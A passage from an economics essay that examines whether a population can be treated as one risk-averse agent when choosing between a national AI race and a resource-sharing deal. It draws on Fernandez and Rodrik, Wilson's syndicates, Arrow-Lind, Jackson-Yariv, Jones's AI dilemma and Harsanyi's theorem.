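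Now suppose the 60 know 20 of them will gain, but not which 20. Each has a one-third chance of gaining 0.2 and a two-thirds chance of losing 0.2, an expected loss of 0.067. All 60 vote against the reform and it fails, although everyone knows a majority would support it once it was in place. Fernandez and Rodrik think this helps explain why businesses in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey showed little enthusiasm for trade reforms, but became the reforms' strongest defenders after authoritarian governments imposed them.

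Uncertainty can also help a bad reform pass. In another of their examples, 10 people are sure to gain 0.3, and 20 of the other 90 will gain as much, while 70 will lose 0.067. Each of the 90 has an expected gain of 0.015, so everyone votes for a reform that 70 of them will regret. Those 70 can repeal the reform once they discover they have lost, whereas voters who reject a good reform never find out who would have gained. Fernandez and Rodrik therefore conclude that this uncertainty favours the status quo. Antonio Ciccone's comment on their paper, also called *Resistance to Reform* (2004), adds that a reform encourages people to move into the activities it rewards. Those who move then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it had they known everything at the start.

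If the status quo is the competition already under way, the deal is the untried reform, and a majority could reject it because they don't know who would benefit. The country might be able to repeal a deal that turned out badly, if it had not fallen too far behind in the meantime. But voters cannot undo a lost race, so the second vote that corrects mistakes in the trade example might never take place.

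Uncertainty about who will be in which group could also increase support for the deal. Suppose the owners in the three-group nation know who they are, but everyone else has an even chance of being a wage earner or an exposed citizen. For these people, the race is as good as getting about 24 units for certain, and the deal is as good as getting about 173. They therefore prefer the deal, and they make up two thirds of the nation. Once they learn which group they are in, the wage earners switch to the owners' side, so two thirds of the nation prefer the race. The odds, the utility curve and the amounts each group would have do not change.

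### Who has gained and lost from AI so far

Most of the measurable gains so far have gone to shareholders. American households held $74 trillion in shares in the second quarter of 2026, up from $63 trillion a quarter earlier, according to *AI wealth effect*, a newsletter from the news site Axios (Peck and Phillips, 2026). The richest 1% held 51% of shares and mutual funds, and the poorest half held less than 1%. If everyone's holdings rise by the same percentage, an average household in the top 1% gains at least 2,500 times as many dollars as an average household in the bottom half.

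Households between the median and the richest tenth held only 11.6% of corporate equities and mutual fund shares in the first quarter of 2026, down from 21.2% in the third quarter of 2002, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). The bottom half held 1.1% in the first quarter of 2026, according to another Federal Reserve series, which leaves about 87% for the top tenth. The owners in the example therefore correspond to much less than a third of the real population.

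The losses are concentrated too. Share prices fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. In *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (Econbrowser, 2026), the economist Menzie Chinn put one week's loss at about $3 trillion and estimated that it would reduce consumer spending by about $80 billion, less than 0.4% of the annual total, partly because wealthy people change their spending little when their wealth changes. People without shares might barely notice a fall of that size. A lasting decline would be more serious for them, because half of the growth in consumption comes from gains in wealth, according to an investment-bank economist quoted by Peck and Phillips.

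The evidence on jobs is more disputed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found no widespread job loss in payroll records covering millions of American workers. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in other occupations, compared with 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and employers appeared to be hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar declines in hiring in the United States and the United Kingdom.

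In a summary of their results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that they have not shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use, and national surveys show smaller gaps than the payroll records. But the gap remains when they exclude technology companies, and it kept growing long after interest rates had peaked.

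Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no rise in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026 relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed. This is compatible with the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure, because a graduate who fails to find work as a programmer and takes a job in a hospital widens that gap but is not unemployed. That graduate has probably still lost something, though much less than someone with no job.

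Together, these studies suggest that the gains go to a small, identifiable group, while the losses so far are modest and fall mainly on people at the start of their careers. The studies are a weak guide to the effects of AGI, which could also replace experienced workers. But they give little reason to think that each citizen will get a fixed share of whatever the nation wins.

### Which exposures depend on who wins

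The race matters to a citizen only to the extent that their prospects depend on its result or on whether it takes place. Shareholders are exposed to the result fairly directly, because a country's AI companies would presumably earn much more after a victory than after a defeat. Investors can reduce this exposure by buying shares in foreign companies, but people without savings can't. People who rely on public services or payments funded by AI profits are also exposed, as are people who would suffer if a rival dominated the country.

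Jobs probably depend much less on the outcome of the race. An employer can replace a junior worker with an AI system from either country, and companies carry the technology across borders. In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) studied 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. When a company adopted AI, the share of junior workers in its foreign branches fell relative to comparable branches of other companies, mainly because its branches employed more senior workers rather than fewer junior ones.

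If a worker with logarithmic utility would lose the same fraction of their income whether their country won, lost or accepted the deal, the loss would hurt them but would not change which option they prefer. The loss matters to the choice if the deal would slow the spread of AI, or if losing income leaves the worker dependent on public payments. In that case, a wage earner in the three-group example becomes an exposed citizen, who needs a 94% chance of victory to prefer the race.

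Some benefits of AI reach people whose country does not win. Babic and Wong (2026) argue in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* that one person's use of a model doesn't leave less of it for others. Anyone can run the open models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and trade in technology gives American households cheaper electronics. Babic and Wong take this as a reason for cooperation, but benefits that continue after a defeat also make the race less frightening for the people who receive them, who could become more willing to gamble. A decisive winner could end these benefits by cutting off access. Babic and Wong point out that OpenAI has excluded Chinese users from its models.

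The local burdens of data centres depend on whether the country races, but hardly on whether it wins. People who live near a large one may face higher electricity bills, noise or pressure on the water supply long before anyone knows the result. If the deal led to less construction, even a small burden could change their preference. Suppose the race costs each wage earner in the three-group nation one unit, win or lose. They would then have 8 after a victory and 3 after a defeat, a gamble they value the same as a certain 4.9. The deal gives them 5, so they would now prefer it, and there would no longer be a majority for the race.

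## When a population can be treated as one risk-averse agent

In the three-group nation, exposed citizens gain so much from the deal that they could pay the owners and wage earners to accept it. Payments like these can give a nation a well-defined risk attitude even when its citizens have very different exposures. Without such payments, most populations have no representative agent.

### A nation that shares like a family

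Economists have often drawn preference curves for whole communities as though each were a single shopper. Samuelson (1956), in *Social Indifference Curves*, proved that such curves do not exist in general, but used a parable about a family to describe a case in which they do. The members have different tastes, but if they always move money to wherever the family thinks it will do the most good, the family chooses like one person. A country that constantly redistributed income in this way would also choose like one person.

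Robert Wilson's theory of syndicates (1968) applied the idea to risk. A syndicate is a group that takes one gamble together and divides the total payoff. The members care only about their own shares, and they divide every total efficiently, meaning that no other division would make one member better off without making another worse off.

A national utility curve follows from this. Suppose citizen *i* receives *yᵢ* units and has a utility curve *uᵢ* and a welfare weight *wᵢ*, a number that says how much the citizen's utility counts in the national total. The national utility of a total *Y* is the greatest weighted sum of utilities that any division of *Y* can produce:

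*U*(*Y*) = maximum of *w*₁*u*₁(*y*₁) + … + *wₙuₙ*(*yₙ*), where *y*₁ + … + *yₙ* = *Y*

Suppose every citizen has logarithmic utility and the weights add up to 1. In the best division of *Y*, an extra unit adds the same weighted utility whoever receives it, since otherwise moving a unit from one citizen to another would raise the sum. Citizen *i*'s marginal utility is 1/*yᵢ*, so *wᵢ*/*yᵢ* is the same for everyone, and each citizen receives *wᵢY*. The national utility is then the weighted sum of log(*wᵢY*), which equals log *Y* plus a constant that does not affect comparisons between gambles.

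If all citizens have logarithmic utility and the nation shares its total efficiently, the nation therefore has logarithmic utility too, whatever weight each citizen is given. Each citizen receives a fixed fraction of the total in every outcome, which is the condition for them all to rank risks to the total in the order given by the nation's utility function.

Citizens with different utility curves can also form a syndicate. A person's risk tolerance, the inverse of risk aversion, is −*u*′/*u*″, where *u*′ is the slope of the utility curve and *u*″ is the rate at which the slope changes. For logarithmic utility, it equals the person's wealth. Someone with tolerance *T* would pay about *σ*²/(2*T*) to avoid a small gamble with mean zero and variance *σ*². For example, a person with $100,000 and logarithmic utility would pay about $5 to avoid a coin toss that wins or loses $1,000. If ten such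 people split the toss equally, each would pay 5 cents to avoid a $100 share, or 50 cents in total, so the group is ten times as risk-tolerant as one member.

In general, a syndicate's risk tolerance is the sum of its members' tolerances. In an efficient division, *wᵢuᵢ*′(*yᵢ*) equals *U*′(*Y*) for every citizen. For this to remain true when *Y* rises slightly, each citizen's share of the increase must equal their own tolerance divided by the nation's. These shares must sum to one, so the individual tolerances sum to the national tolerance. More tolerant citizens therefore take a larger share of every gain and loss.

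*Optimal Risk Sharing in Society* (2022), a review of the theory, concludes that a nation is less risk-averse than its citizens, which helps explain why states build railways and harbours that would be too risky for any individual. This holds only for gambles of a fixed dollar size. A nation with logarithmic utility is exactly as averse as its citizens to a gamble that might multiply or divide its total wealth. The race in the Forethought example is such a gamble.

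### Compensation in the three-group nation

At even odds, the race is worth as much as a sure 10,000 units to owners, 6 to wage earners and about 100 to exposed citizens. The deal would give them 9,000, 5 and 6,000, so owners and wage earners would prefer the race. But the deal's total of 15,005 units is enough to give every group what the race is worth to it, with about 4,899 left over. If exposed citizens gave slightly more than 1,000 units to the owners and slightly more than 1 to the wage earners, they would still have almost 5,000, and everyone would prefer the deal. The ex ante Pareto principle would then rank the deal above the race.

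The surplus of 4,899 units means only that the deal could benefit everyone. Somebody has to promise the payments before the nation chooses, the recipients have to believe the promise, and the payments have to arrive. Once the nation has signed the deal, exposed citizens no longer need the owners' consent and have a reason to vote against paying them. A promise to raise the owners from 9,000 units to 10,001 works only if they are almost certain they will be paid, while a promise to raise them to 11,000 works if they think payment is at least 53% likely.

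The nation's apparent risk attitude also depends on which outcomes the transfers cover. If citizens can make transfers under the deal but not after a race, some version of the deal is better for everyone as long as the chance of winning is below about 74%. If they could also share the results of the race efficiently, the race would become more attractive and the threshold would fall to 61%, the same as for a single agent who holds the totals. But owners hold 5,000 of the 5,005 units that remain after a defeat. The nation would have to make these owners share their wealth to behave like that agent, when some of the wealth was abroad and a rival power might be in control.

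Insurance markets could in principle replace the transfers. In his Oxford lecture slides, *Heterogeneous Agents in Macroeconomics*, Jamilov (2023) explains that one can construct a representative agent if markets are complete, meaning that people can insure against every possible loss. Jamilov calls complete markets unrealistic and cites an estimate that people's consumption changes by about two thirds of any lasting change in their income. With complete markets, their consumption would not change at all. A further problem is that defeat in an AI race might ruin the insurers too.

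### Spreading a risk over many taxpayers

Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued in 1970 that a government should largely ignore risk when it evaluates a public investment. If their argument held for all national gambles, a nation would be nearly risk-neutral even if its citizens were not, and the case for a guaranteed share would mostly disappear.

Suppose a public project is equally likely to gain or lose $1 billion, and that each taxpayer has $100,000 and logarithmic utility. If a million taxpayers share the result equally, each gains or loses $1,000 and would pay about $5 to avoid the risk, or $5 million in total. If 100 million share it, each gains or loses $10 and would pay about a twentieth of a cent, or $50,000 in total. The cost of bearing a small risk is roughly proportional to the square of the amount at stake, so the total cost shrinks towards zero as the number of taxpayers grows.

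Arrow and Lind emphasised that their result comes from spreading each risk over many people, not from pooling many investments whose gains and losses offset one another (quoted in Gardner, 1979, *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*). The result therefore does not require a nation to run the AI race more than once.

The problem is the other conditions, which Foldes and Rees examined in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (1977). The government must collect all the benefits and pay all the costs, then pass on the net result through taxes. That result must be statistically independent of what people would earn without the project, and each person's share of it must shrink towards zero as the population grows.

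Shares do not shrink in this way when the project has to grow with the population, as an electricity grid does, or when its benefit is a public good, which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. The race has both features, since a larger country generally has more to win and lose, and foreign domination is no milder for each person when more people suffer it. If every citizen stands to gain or lose $1,000 whatever the size of the population, and the risk costs each of them the equivalent of $5, the total cost of the risk is $5 million for a million people and $500 million for 100 million.

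The independence condition fails because the race could change wages, savings and the value of almost everything people own. The government would not collect all the gains either, since much of the wealth from AI goes to shareholders. Foldes and Rees find that ordinary taxation makes the conditions even stricter. Apart from some special cases, the theorem requires that the project's income be untaxed and that the government use none of it for public spending. But the exposed citizens in the three-group nation live on public payments from AI wealth.

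Arrow and Lind's argument is more convincing for small parts of AI policy. A $10 billion subsidy for a chip factory costs each American about $30, so the government could reasonably be almost risk-neutral about whether the factory succeeds. The same government could still be very cautious about a gamble on national dominance.

### Populations without a representative agent

The economist W. M. Gorman showed in 1953 that everyone must spend an additional dollar in the same way for a community's purchases to depend only on prices and its total income, regardless of how its members divide that income. Moving a dollar from a billionaire to a cleaner, for example, could not change the demand for bread or yachts. Jerison (1997), in *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*, calls communities that meet this condition "extremely implausible".

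Gorman's result concerns purchases, but economists who use a representative agent usually assume a utility function for it directly. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, therefore asked when this function can belong to the same family as the citizens' own. Each citizen has a utility function *V*(*x*; *a*), where *x* is what the citizen receives and *a* is a personal characteristic such as the degree of risk aversion. The representative agent has the same function with its own characteristic *ā*.

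Their first theorem covers private outcomes, where citizens can receive different amounts. The average of the citizens' utilities must equal the representative agent's utility from the average amount, however unequal the amounts are:

*λ*₁*V*(*x*₁; *a*₁) + … + *λₙV*(*xₙ*; *aₙ*) = *V*(*λ*₁*x*₁ + … + *λₙxₙ*; *ā*)

The *λ*s are weights that add up to 1, such as each group's fraction of the population. Jackson and Yariv prove that the equation can hold only if *V*(*x*; *a*) = *cx* + *h*(*a*), with the same *c* for everyone. Every citizen's utility must therefore rise in a straight line with *x*, which makes everyone risk-neutral.

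This is because the representative agent's utility depends only on the average amount. If two citizens with logarithmic utility have 5 units each, their average utility is 0.70. If one has 1 unit and the other has 9, the average amount is still 5, but their average utility is only 0.48. No single utility curve can assign both values to 5 units. To avoid this conflict, an extra unit must be worth the same to every citizen, however much they already have.

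This is consistent with Wilson's theory, because a syndicate whose weights imply shares of 5 and 5 units never gives its members 1 and 9. The logarithmic national curve exists because efficient sharing rules out almost every possible distribution, so the curve does not apply to a country that cannot promise such sharing.

The second theorem covers common outcomes, which are the same for everyone, such as national independence or human extinction. Its condition is weaker because differences in distribution no longer matter. For every mix of citizens, some representative agent must rank common outcomes by the average of the citizens' utilities. Jackson and Yariv prove, under mild assumptions, that this is possible only if *V*(*x*; *a*) = *h*(*a*)*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*). Everyone's utility must combine the same two curves, *f* and *g*, and citizens can differ only in how much weight they give *f*.

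To see why, we can label each type of citizen with the utility it gets from one chosen outcome. Averaging the utilities of several types also averages their labels, so the representative agent must have the average label. The agent's utility must also equal the citizens' average at every other outcome, so utility at each outcome must be a linear function of the label. Each type's utility curve is therefore the sum of one fixed curve and a second fixed curve multiplied by the type's label.

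The curves economists use most often fail this test. One common family has constant relative risk aversion, where the coefficient −*xu*″/*u*′ is the same at every level of wealth. It is 1 for the logarithm and one half for the square root. People with such curves make the same choice between two gambles if someone multiplies every amount by the same number. But in a mixed population, the average curve has the coefficient

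(*λ*₁*a*₁*x*^(−*a*₁) + … + *λₙaₙx*^(−*aₙ*)) / (*λ*₁*x*^(−*a*₁) + … + *λₙx*^(−*aₙ*))

which changes with the size of the prize, *x*, unless all the citizens have the same coefficient.

Suppose a nation has two equally weighted citizens, one with logarithmic utility and one with square-root utility. Each would receive 10,000 units after a victory and 1 after a defeat. At 1 unit, the nation's coefficient of relative risk aversion is 0.75, halfway between theirs. At 10,000 units, an additional unit adds a hundred times as much utility for the square-root citizen as for the logarithmic one. The average therefore gives far more weight to the square-root citizen, who is more tolerant of risk, and the coefficient falls to 0.505.

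| | Coefficient at 1 unit | Coefficient at 10,000 units | Sure amount as good as the race at even odds | Chance of winning above which the race beats a sure 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic citizen | 1 | 1 | 100 | 92% |
| Square-root citizen | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2,550 | 70% |
| Equal mix of the two | 0.75 | 0.505 | 2,392 | 71% |
| Agent with a constant 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 915 | 82% |

An analyst who measured this mixed nation's risk aversion with small gambles would find a coefficient of about 0.75. If the analyst assumed that the coefficient was constant, as it is in most models, they would value the race at 915 units, when it is worth 2,392 to the nation. If the chance of winning were between 71% and 82%, the analyst would recommend the deal even though the nation prefers the race.

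One can reply that the mixed nation still has a utility curve, even if the curve has no familiar name. Jackson and Yariv accept this for common outcomes, which all citizens share. If every citizen is risk-averse about such an outcome, the nation is too, because a weighted sum of concave utility curves is concave. The second theorem therefore leaves room for national risk aversion, but it undermines the practice of describing the strength of that aversion with one number, and the case for a particular deal depends on that strength. The reply is weaker for private outcomes, because without efficient sharing the average utility depends on who gets what as well as on the total.

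*Approximate Aggregation under Uncertainty* (Polemarchakis, Selden and colleagues, 1986) showed that people who agree about the odds and whose incomes do not depend on prices have an approximate representative agent. Its risk tolerance is the sum of theirs, measured at the point where nobody's consumption is uncertain. The approximation may be good enough for ordinary investments, which move people only a short distance from that point, but a gamble between 1 unit and 10,000 moves them very far from it.

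### Bolder citizens and a more cautious nation

Jouini, Napp and Nocetti (2013) found in *Collective risk aversion* that a population does not always become more risk-tolerant when its members do, even when they share risk efficiently. They studied two people who each have constant relative risk aversion. As one of them becomes more risk-tolerant, the pair's tolerance may rise throughout, or it may rise and then fall, depending on their combined wealth.

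Suppose one person has logarithmic utility, the other has square-root utility, and their weights are such that they split 200 units equally. Their risk tolerances are 100 and 200, so the pair's is 300. If the second person's coefficient of relative risk aversion falls from one half to one quarter, that person's tolerance rises to 400 and the pair's to 500.

Now suppose their total is only 20 units. The more tolerant person absorbs most of the shortfall and keeps 2.9 units, while the other keeps 17.1. The pair's tolerance is 17.1 plus twice 2.9, or about 22.9. If the more tolerant person is instead the bolder type, they keep only 0.16 units, and the pair's tolerance falls to about 20.5. People who agree to bear the losses have little left when the losses come, so they add little to the group's willingness to take further risks. If some citizens become less afraid of risk, their country could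 therefore become bolder about gambles in good times but more timid after a defeat.

The problem is worse when the nation ranks unequal distributions as well as totals. In *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?*, Hayashi (2020) considers two requirements. The nation must satisfy the ex ante Pareto principle, and it must not become less risk-averse when all its citizens become more risk-averse. Hayashi uses Harsanyi's theorem, which makes national utility a weighted sum of citizens' utilities, to prove that only a kind of dictatorship meets both. As long as citizens' rankings of riskless outcomes do not change, the nation must always copy one person's risk preferences.

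Suppose a nation has two citizens whose utilities count equally. The deal gives one of them 100 units and the other nothing, while the race gives each of them either 30 or 45 units, with even odds. If both citizens are risk-neutral, total expected utility is 100 for the deal and 75 for the race. If both have square-root utility, which is more cautious, the totals are 10 for the deal and about 12.2 for the race, so the more cautious nation chooses the race, even though it is the gamble. Adding up more sharply curved utilities makes the nation dislike inequality as well as risk, and here the dislike of inequality has the stronger effect.

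Hayashi sees two possible responses. We can accept that citizens' attitudes to risk should affect how a nation ranks distributions even when nothing is uncertain, or we can stop treating those attitudes as mere matters of taste, which would weaken the case for the Pareto principle. The first seems more acceptable, but it means that a national risk attitude is partly a judgement about inequality. *Inequality aversion and risk aversion* (Chambers, 2012) finds a similar connection within households that share optimally. Under certain conditions, a household that is more averse to inequality between its members' certainty equivalents also chooses more cautiously as a group.

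### When the representative disagrees with everyone

Even if a nation behaves exactly like one person, it may be wrong to attribute that person's preferences to the nation. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, points out that the representative individual can prefer one situation to another when every real person prefers the second, even if the representative's purchases always match the community's. Kirman concludes that economists should abandon the representative agent.

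Jerison, who found the first numerical example of a representative disagreeing with the real consumers in 1984, thinks abandoning the representative agent would go too far. In that example, less than 0.5% of the community's income was enough to bring them into agreement. Jerison later constructed a community where, after a price doubles, compensating every consumer takes 56% more total income than compensating the representative. But people in that community buy more of one good when its price rises, which is rare. Jerison proves that the disagreement cannot be large for the price changes economists usually study if people have fixed shares of total income and buy more of everything as they get richer.

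Jerison's defence is persuasive for a petrol tax but gives little support for treating a population as one agent in an AI race, which could drastically change people's shares of national income. Kirman separately objects that when a policy affects people differently, the agent who represented them before the change may not represent them afterwards. An agent fitted to the choices Americans make today represents a population with today's distribution of wealth. Economists would need a different agent after a victory that enriched shareholders or a defeat that spared only people with property abroad.

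Market behaviour is an equally doubtful guide to what individuals want. *Individual vs. Aggregate Preferences* describes an economy in which everyone likes risk, yet risky investments must offer extra returns, as they would if investors were risk-averse. An analyst therefore could not safely infer that Americans are cautious from the extra returns that American financial markets offer for bearing risk.

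### One coefficient and the risk of extinction

The value chosen for a single national coefficient of risk aversion can decide the answer to a question about AI almost by itself. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how long a society should use an AI system that raises living standards but might kill everyone. In the main example, each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. All citizens have the same consumption and the same constant coefficient of relative risk aversion.

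Using AI for another year is worthwhile if the extra consumption is worth more than the lives AI puts at risk. Jones measures the value of a year of life as a multiple of annual consumption. In the United States today, the multiple is about 6, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and annual consumption is around $40,000 per person. The multiple rises as people get richer, and society should stop using AI when it reaches the growth rate divided by the risk, which is 10.

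With logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life is 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption, with today's consumption counted as 1. It reaches 10 when consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years. With a coefficient of 2, the value is 1 less than seven times consumption, so it reaches 10 after consumption rises 57%. A coefficient above 1 puts a ceiling on utility, so even infinite consumption would be only modestly better than what people have now.

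The first three rows of the table are Jones's results. The last row applies the same rule to a population in which half the citizens have one coefficient and half have the other, their utilities count equally, and an additional dollar today is worth the same to all of them.

| Coefficient of relative risk aversion | Growth in consumption | Years of use | Accepted chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
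| 1 for everyone | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 for everyone | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 for everyone | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |
| 1 for half and 2 for half | 174% | 10.1 | 10% |

Jones stresses that the risk figures are invented. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should stop at once whatever the coefficient, because the growth rate divided by the risk is then 5, below today's value of 6. The conclusion also changes if AI makes people live longer, since extra years of life do not lose value as quickly as extra consumption does. But at an annual risk of 1%, raising the coefficient from 1 to 2 cuts the extinction risk society should accept from one in three to one in twenty-five.

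Jones notes that people with different incomes or attitudes to risk will disagree about such a gamble. Suppose everyone has a coefficient of 2 and would see their consumption grow at the same rate. A person who consumes half the national average would want to use the AI for more than 11 years and accept an 11% chance of extinction. A person who consumes twice the average would want to stop immediately, because they already value a year of life at 13 times their annual consumption, above the stopping point of 10.

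In *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, the forum writer harsimony reworks the calculation and calls the assumption that society can decide collectively "a big if". Even if it can, neither half of the mixed population would choose the collective answer of a 10% chance of extinction, since one half wants to accept 33% and the other 4%. The answer also depends on how much each half counts. If the logarithmic citizens have three times the weight of the others, the accepted chance rises to 19%, although nobody's attitude to risk has changed.

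## Adding up citizens' utilities: Harsanyi's theorem and its limits

A utility curve for national totals works only if the nation can promise to share its gains and losses efficiently. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, avoided this problem by ranking complete outcomes, which specify what every citizen has, instead of totals. The theorem has three premises:

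1. Every citizen ranks gambles by expected utility.
2. The nation's ranking of gambles also follows expected utility.
3. The ex ante Pareto principle holds. In the version that Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, give, the nation must be indifferent between two gambles if every citizen is. It must also prefer one gamble to another if at least one citizen does and no citizen has the opposite preference.

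If all three are true, the nation's utility is a weighted sum of the citizens' utilities:

*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + … + *wₙuₙ*

The welfare weights, *w*₁ to *wₙ*, are all positive. Harsanyi's nation need not be able to move money between citizens, unlike Wilson's syndicates, which also maximise a weighted sum but rely on transfers between members. The theorem does require everyone to use the same probabilities, so it does not cover citizens who disagree about the odds of winning.

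### Why the utilities add up

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give an elementary proof for a society of two people, Ann and Bob. Let each person's utility be zero at their own worst outcome, and let the nation's utility be zero when both have their worst outcomes. We want to find the nation's utility when Ann's utility is *a* and Bob's is *b*.

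Consider two coin tosses. In the shared toss, heads gives both of them their good outcomes and tails leaves both with their worst. In the opposed toss, heads gives only Ann her good outcome and tails gives only Bob his. Each person has a 50% chance of their good outcome in either toss, so both people are indifferent between the tosses. By the ex ante Pareto principle, the nation must be indifferent too. Since the nation follows expected utility, the two tosses must have the same average national utility:

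½*U*(*a*, *b*) + ½*U*(0, 0) = ½*U*(*a*, 0) + ½*U*(0, *b*)

*U*(0, 0) is zero, so *U*(*a*, *b*) = *U*(*a*, 0) + *U*(0, *b*). The nation's utility is the sum of a part that depends only on Ann and a part that depends only on Bob.

If Bob gets his worst outcome whatever happens, only Ann has anything at stake, so the nation must rank gambles as she does. Two utility functions that rank all gambles the same way can differ only in their zero and their unit. The zeros are the same here, so *U*(*a*, 0) is Ann's utility multiplied by a positive number, her weight. The same reasoning gives Bob's weight.

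This proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur together with any outcome for Bob. But if Ann and Bob live in the same country, it cannot win the AI race for one and lose it for the other. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that the theorem holds without this assumption, though the proof is harder and more than one set of weights may fit the nation's ranking. In the extreme case where each outcome gives all citizens the same utility, every set of positive weights produces the same ranking.

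### What the theorem gives the argument for the deal

In the nation of owners, wage earners and exposed citizens, most people prefer the race at even odds. The table adds up the utilities of one member of each group, weighted equally.

| | Race at even odds | Deal |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | 4.00 | 3.95 |
| Wage earners | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Exposed citizens | 2.00 | 3.78 |
| Sum | 6.78 | 8.43 |

The exposed citizens' strong preference for the deal outweighs the other groups' weak preferences for the race unless the chance of winning is above 83%.

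This helps the argument for the deal, which needs citizens' preferences to combine into one national ranking of gambles. Harsanyi's sum provides a complete and consistent ranking, even in a population with no representative agent and no transfers. But that ranking depends on how resources are divided among citizens, not just on the total. If the deal left each exposed citizen with 1 unit and gave the other 5,999 to an owner, the total would still be 15,005, but the sum of utilities would fall to 4.88 and the race would rank above the deal. A claim that the nation prefers "half of the resources" to a gamble on all of them is therefore incomplete without an account of how the nation would divide that half.

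The theorem also does not fix the weights, since any set of positive weights gives a ranking that meets the three premises. If owners and wage earners each counted more than about 14 times as much as exposed citizens, the national ranking would favour the race at even odds. Whenever the citizens disagree, some weights favour the race and others favour the deal. As Mongin and Pivato point out, Harsanyi recognised in 1955 that each observer would bring personal weights, and they regret that he later abandoned this view.

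### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Equal weights mean little until we fix the units of each citizen's utility. Ann's choices between gambles stay the same if we multiply all her utilities by ten, but her influence on the national sum becomes ten times as large. For this reason, Greaves accepts in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Harsanyi's theorem supports at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

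Even with equal weights and unchanged preferences, the units used to measure each citizen's utility can determine whether the race or the deal scores higher. In the earlier example of a mixed nation, one citizen has logarithmic utility and the other square-root utility, and each would have 10,000 units after a victory, 1 after a defeat and 5,000 under the deal. If the chance of winning is 80%, adding base-ten logarithms to square roots gives the race a score of 83.4 and the deal 74.4. If we instead rescale each citizen's utility so that defeat is worth 0 and victory 1, the race scores 1.60 and the deal 1.63.

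Karni and Weymark (2024) defend rescaling everyone's utility to run from 0 to 1. They add an axiom of impartiality to Harsanyi's premises. Under this axiom, the nation must be indifferent if two citizens have opposite preferences of equal strength on this scale and nobody else cares.

With this rescaling, the race is better than the deal for the three-group nation when the chance of winning is above 55%, rather than above 83%. On the new scale, a citizen's utility from the deal equals the chance of winning at which that citizen would be indifferent between the deal and the race. This is 42% for owners, 28% for wage earners and 94% for exposed citizens, which averages to 55%. The rescaling is impartial in one sense, but it gives a wage earner who could end up with either 4 or 9 units the same influence as an exposed citizen who could end up with either 1 or 9,991. *Fair Utilitarianism* (2017)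 proposes a different scale, on which a transfer from a rich person to a poor one always raises welfare and a population with more risk-averse people always has lower welfare.

Harsanyi's solution was to imagine an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being any member of society. For someone with a one-third chance of being in each of the three groups, the race at even odds is as good as a sure 182 units, and the deal is as good as a sure 646. The calculation is easy because all three groups have the same utility curve. If citizens' curves differ, the observer has to compare life as a cautious person with life as a bold one. Mongin and Pivato also report the economist Prasanta Pattanaik's objection that the observer must have some attitude to risk, and since this is a matter of taste, different observers can reach different rankings.

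The philosopher John Rawls rejected using probabilities behind such a veil of ignorance and argued that people should choose the option with the best worst case. The deal leaves nobody with less than 5 units, while the race could leave someone with 1. The deal is therefore better by Rawls's rule, even if the nation has a 99% chance of winning the race.

### Whether the sum measures welfare

Harsanyi took the theorem to support utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark object that the theorem adds up utilities, which may represent only people's choices between gambles, not their welfare. This is Dietrich's distinction between welfare and utility, applied to a whole population.

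Suppose everyone's welfare in the three-group nation is proportional to their resources, and their utility is logarithmic only because they dislike risk in welfare. At even odds, the race has an expected total welfare of 17,502.5 units, compared with 15,005 for the deal. A government that wanted the highest expected total welfare would race, even though the deal has the higher sum of expected utilities. If the citizens are instead neutral about risk in welfare, their welfare is also logarithmic in resources, and the deal is better by both measures.

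Harsanyi replied that someone who agrees to rank policies by a sum of utilities, but refuses to call the utilities welfare, is a utilitarian engaged in a "camouflage operation". Greaves, who calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup", offers a better defence. Before decision theory, people could say that one life was better than another, but the word "well-being" may not have referred to any definite quantity. If so, there was no fact about whether one improvement was exactly twice as large as another, and Harsanyi was free to choose utility as the measure of well-being.

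This defence is plausible, but utility is not the only candidate measure of welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several others, such as asking how many years in mediocre health are as good as one year in good health. If people already had one of these measures in mind, Sen's objection would stand. Mongin and Pivato take a middle position, arguing that Sen showed only that utility might not measure welfare, and that theorists have since found extra assumptions under which it would. Mongin (1994) restated the theorem to cover many possible sets of citizens' utilities at once, and argued that this answers at least one of Sen's main objections.

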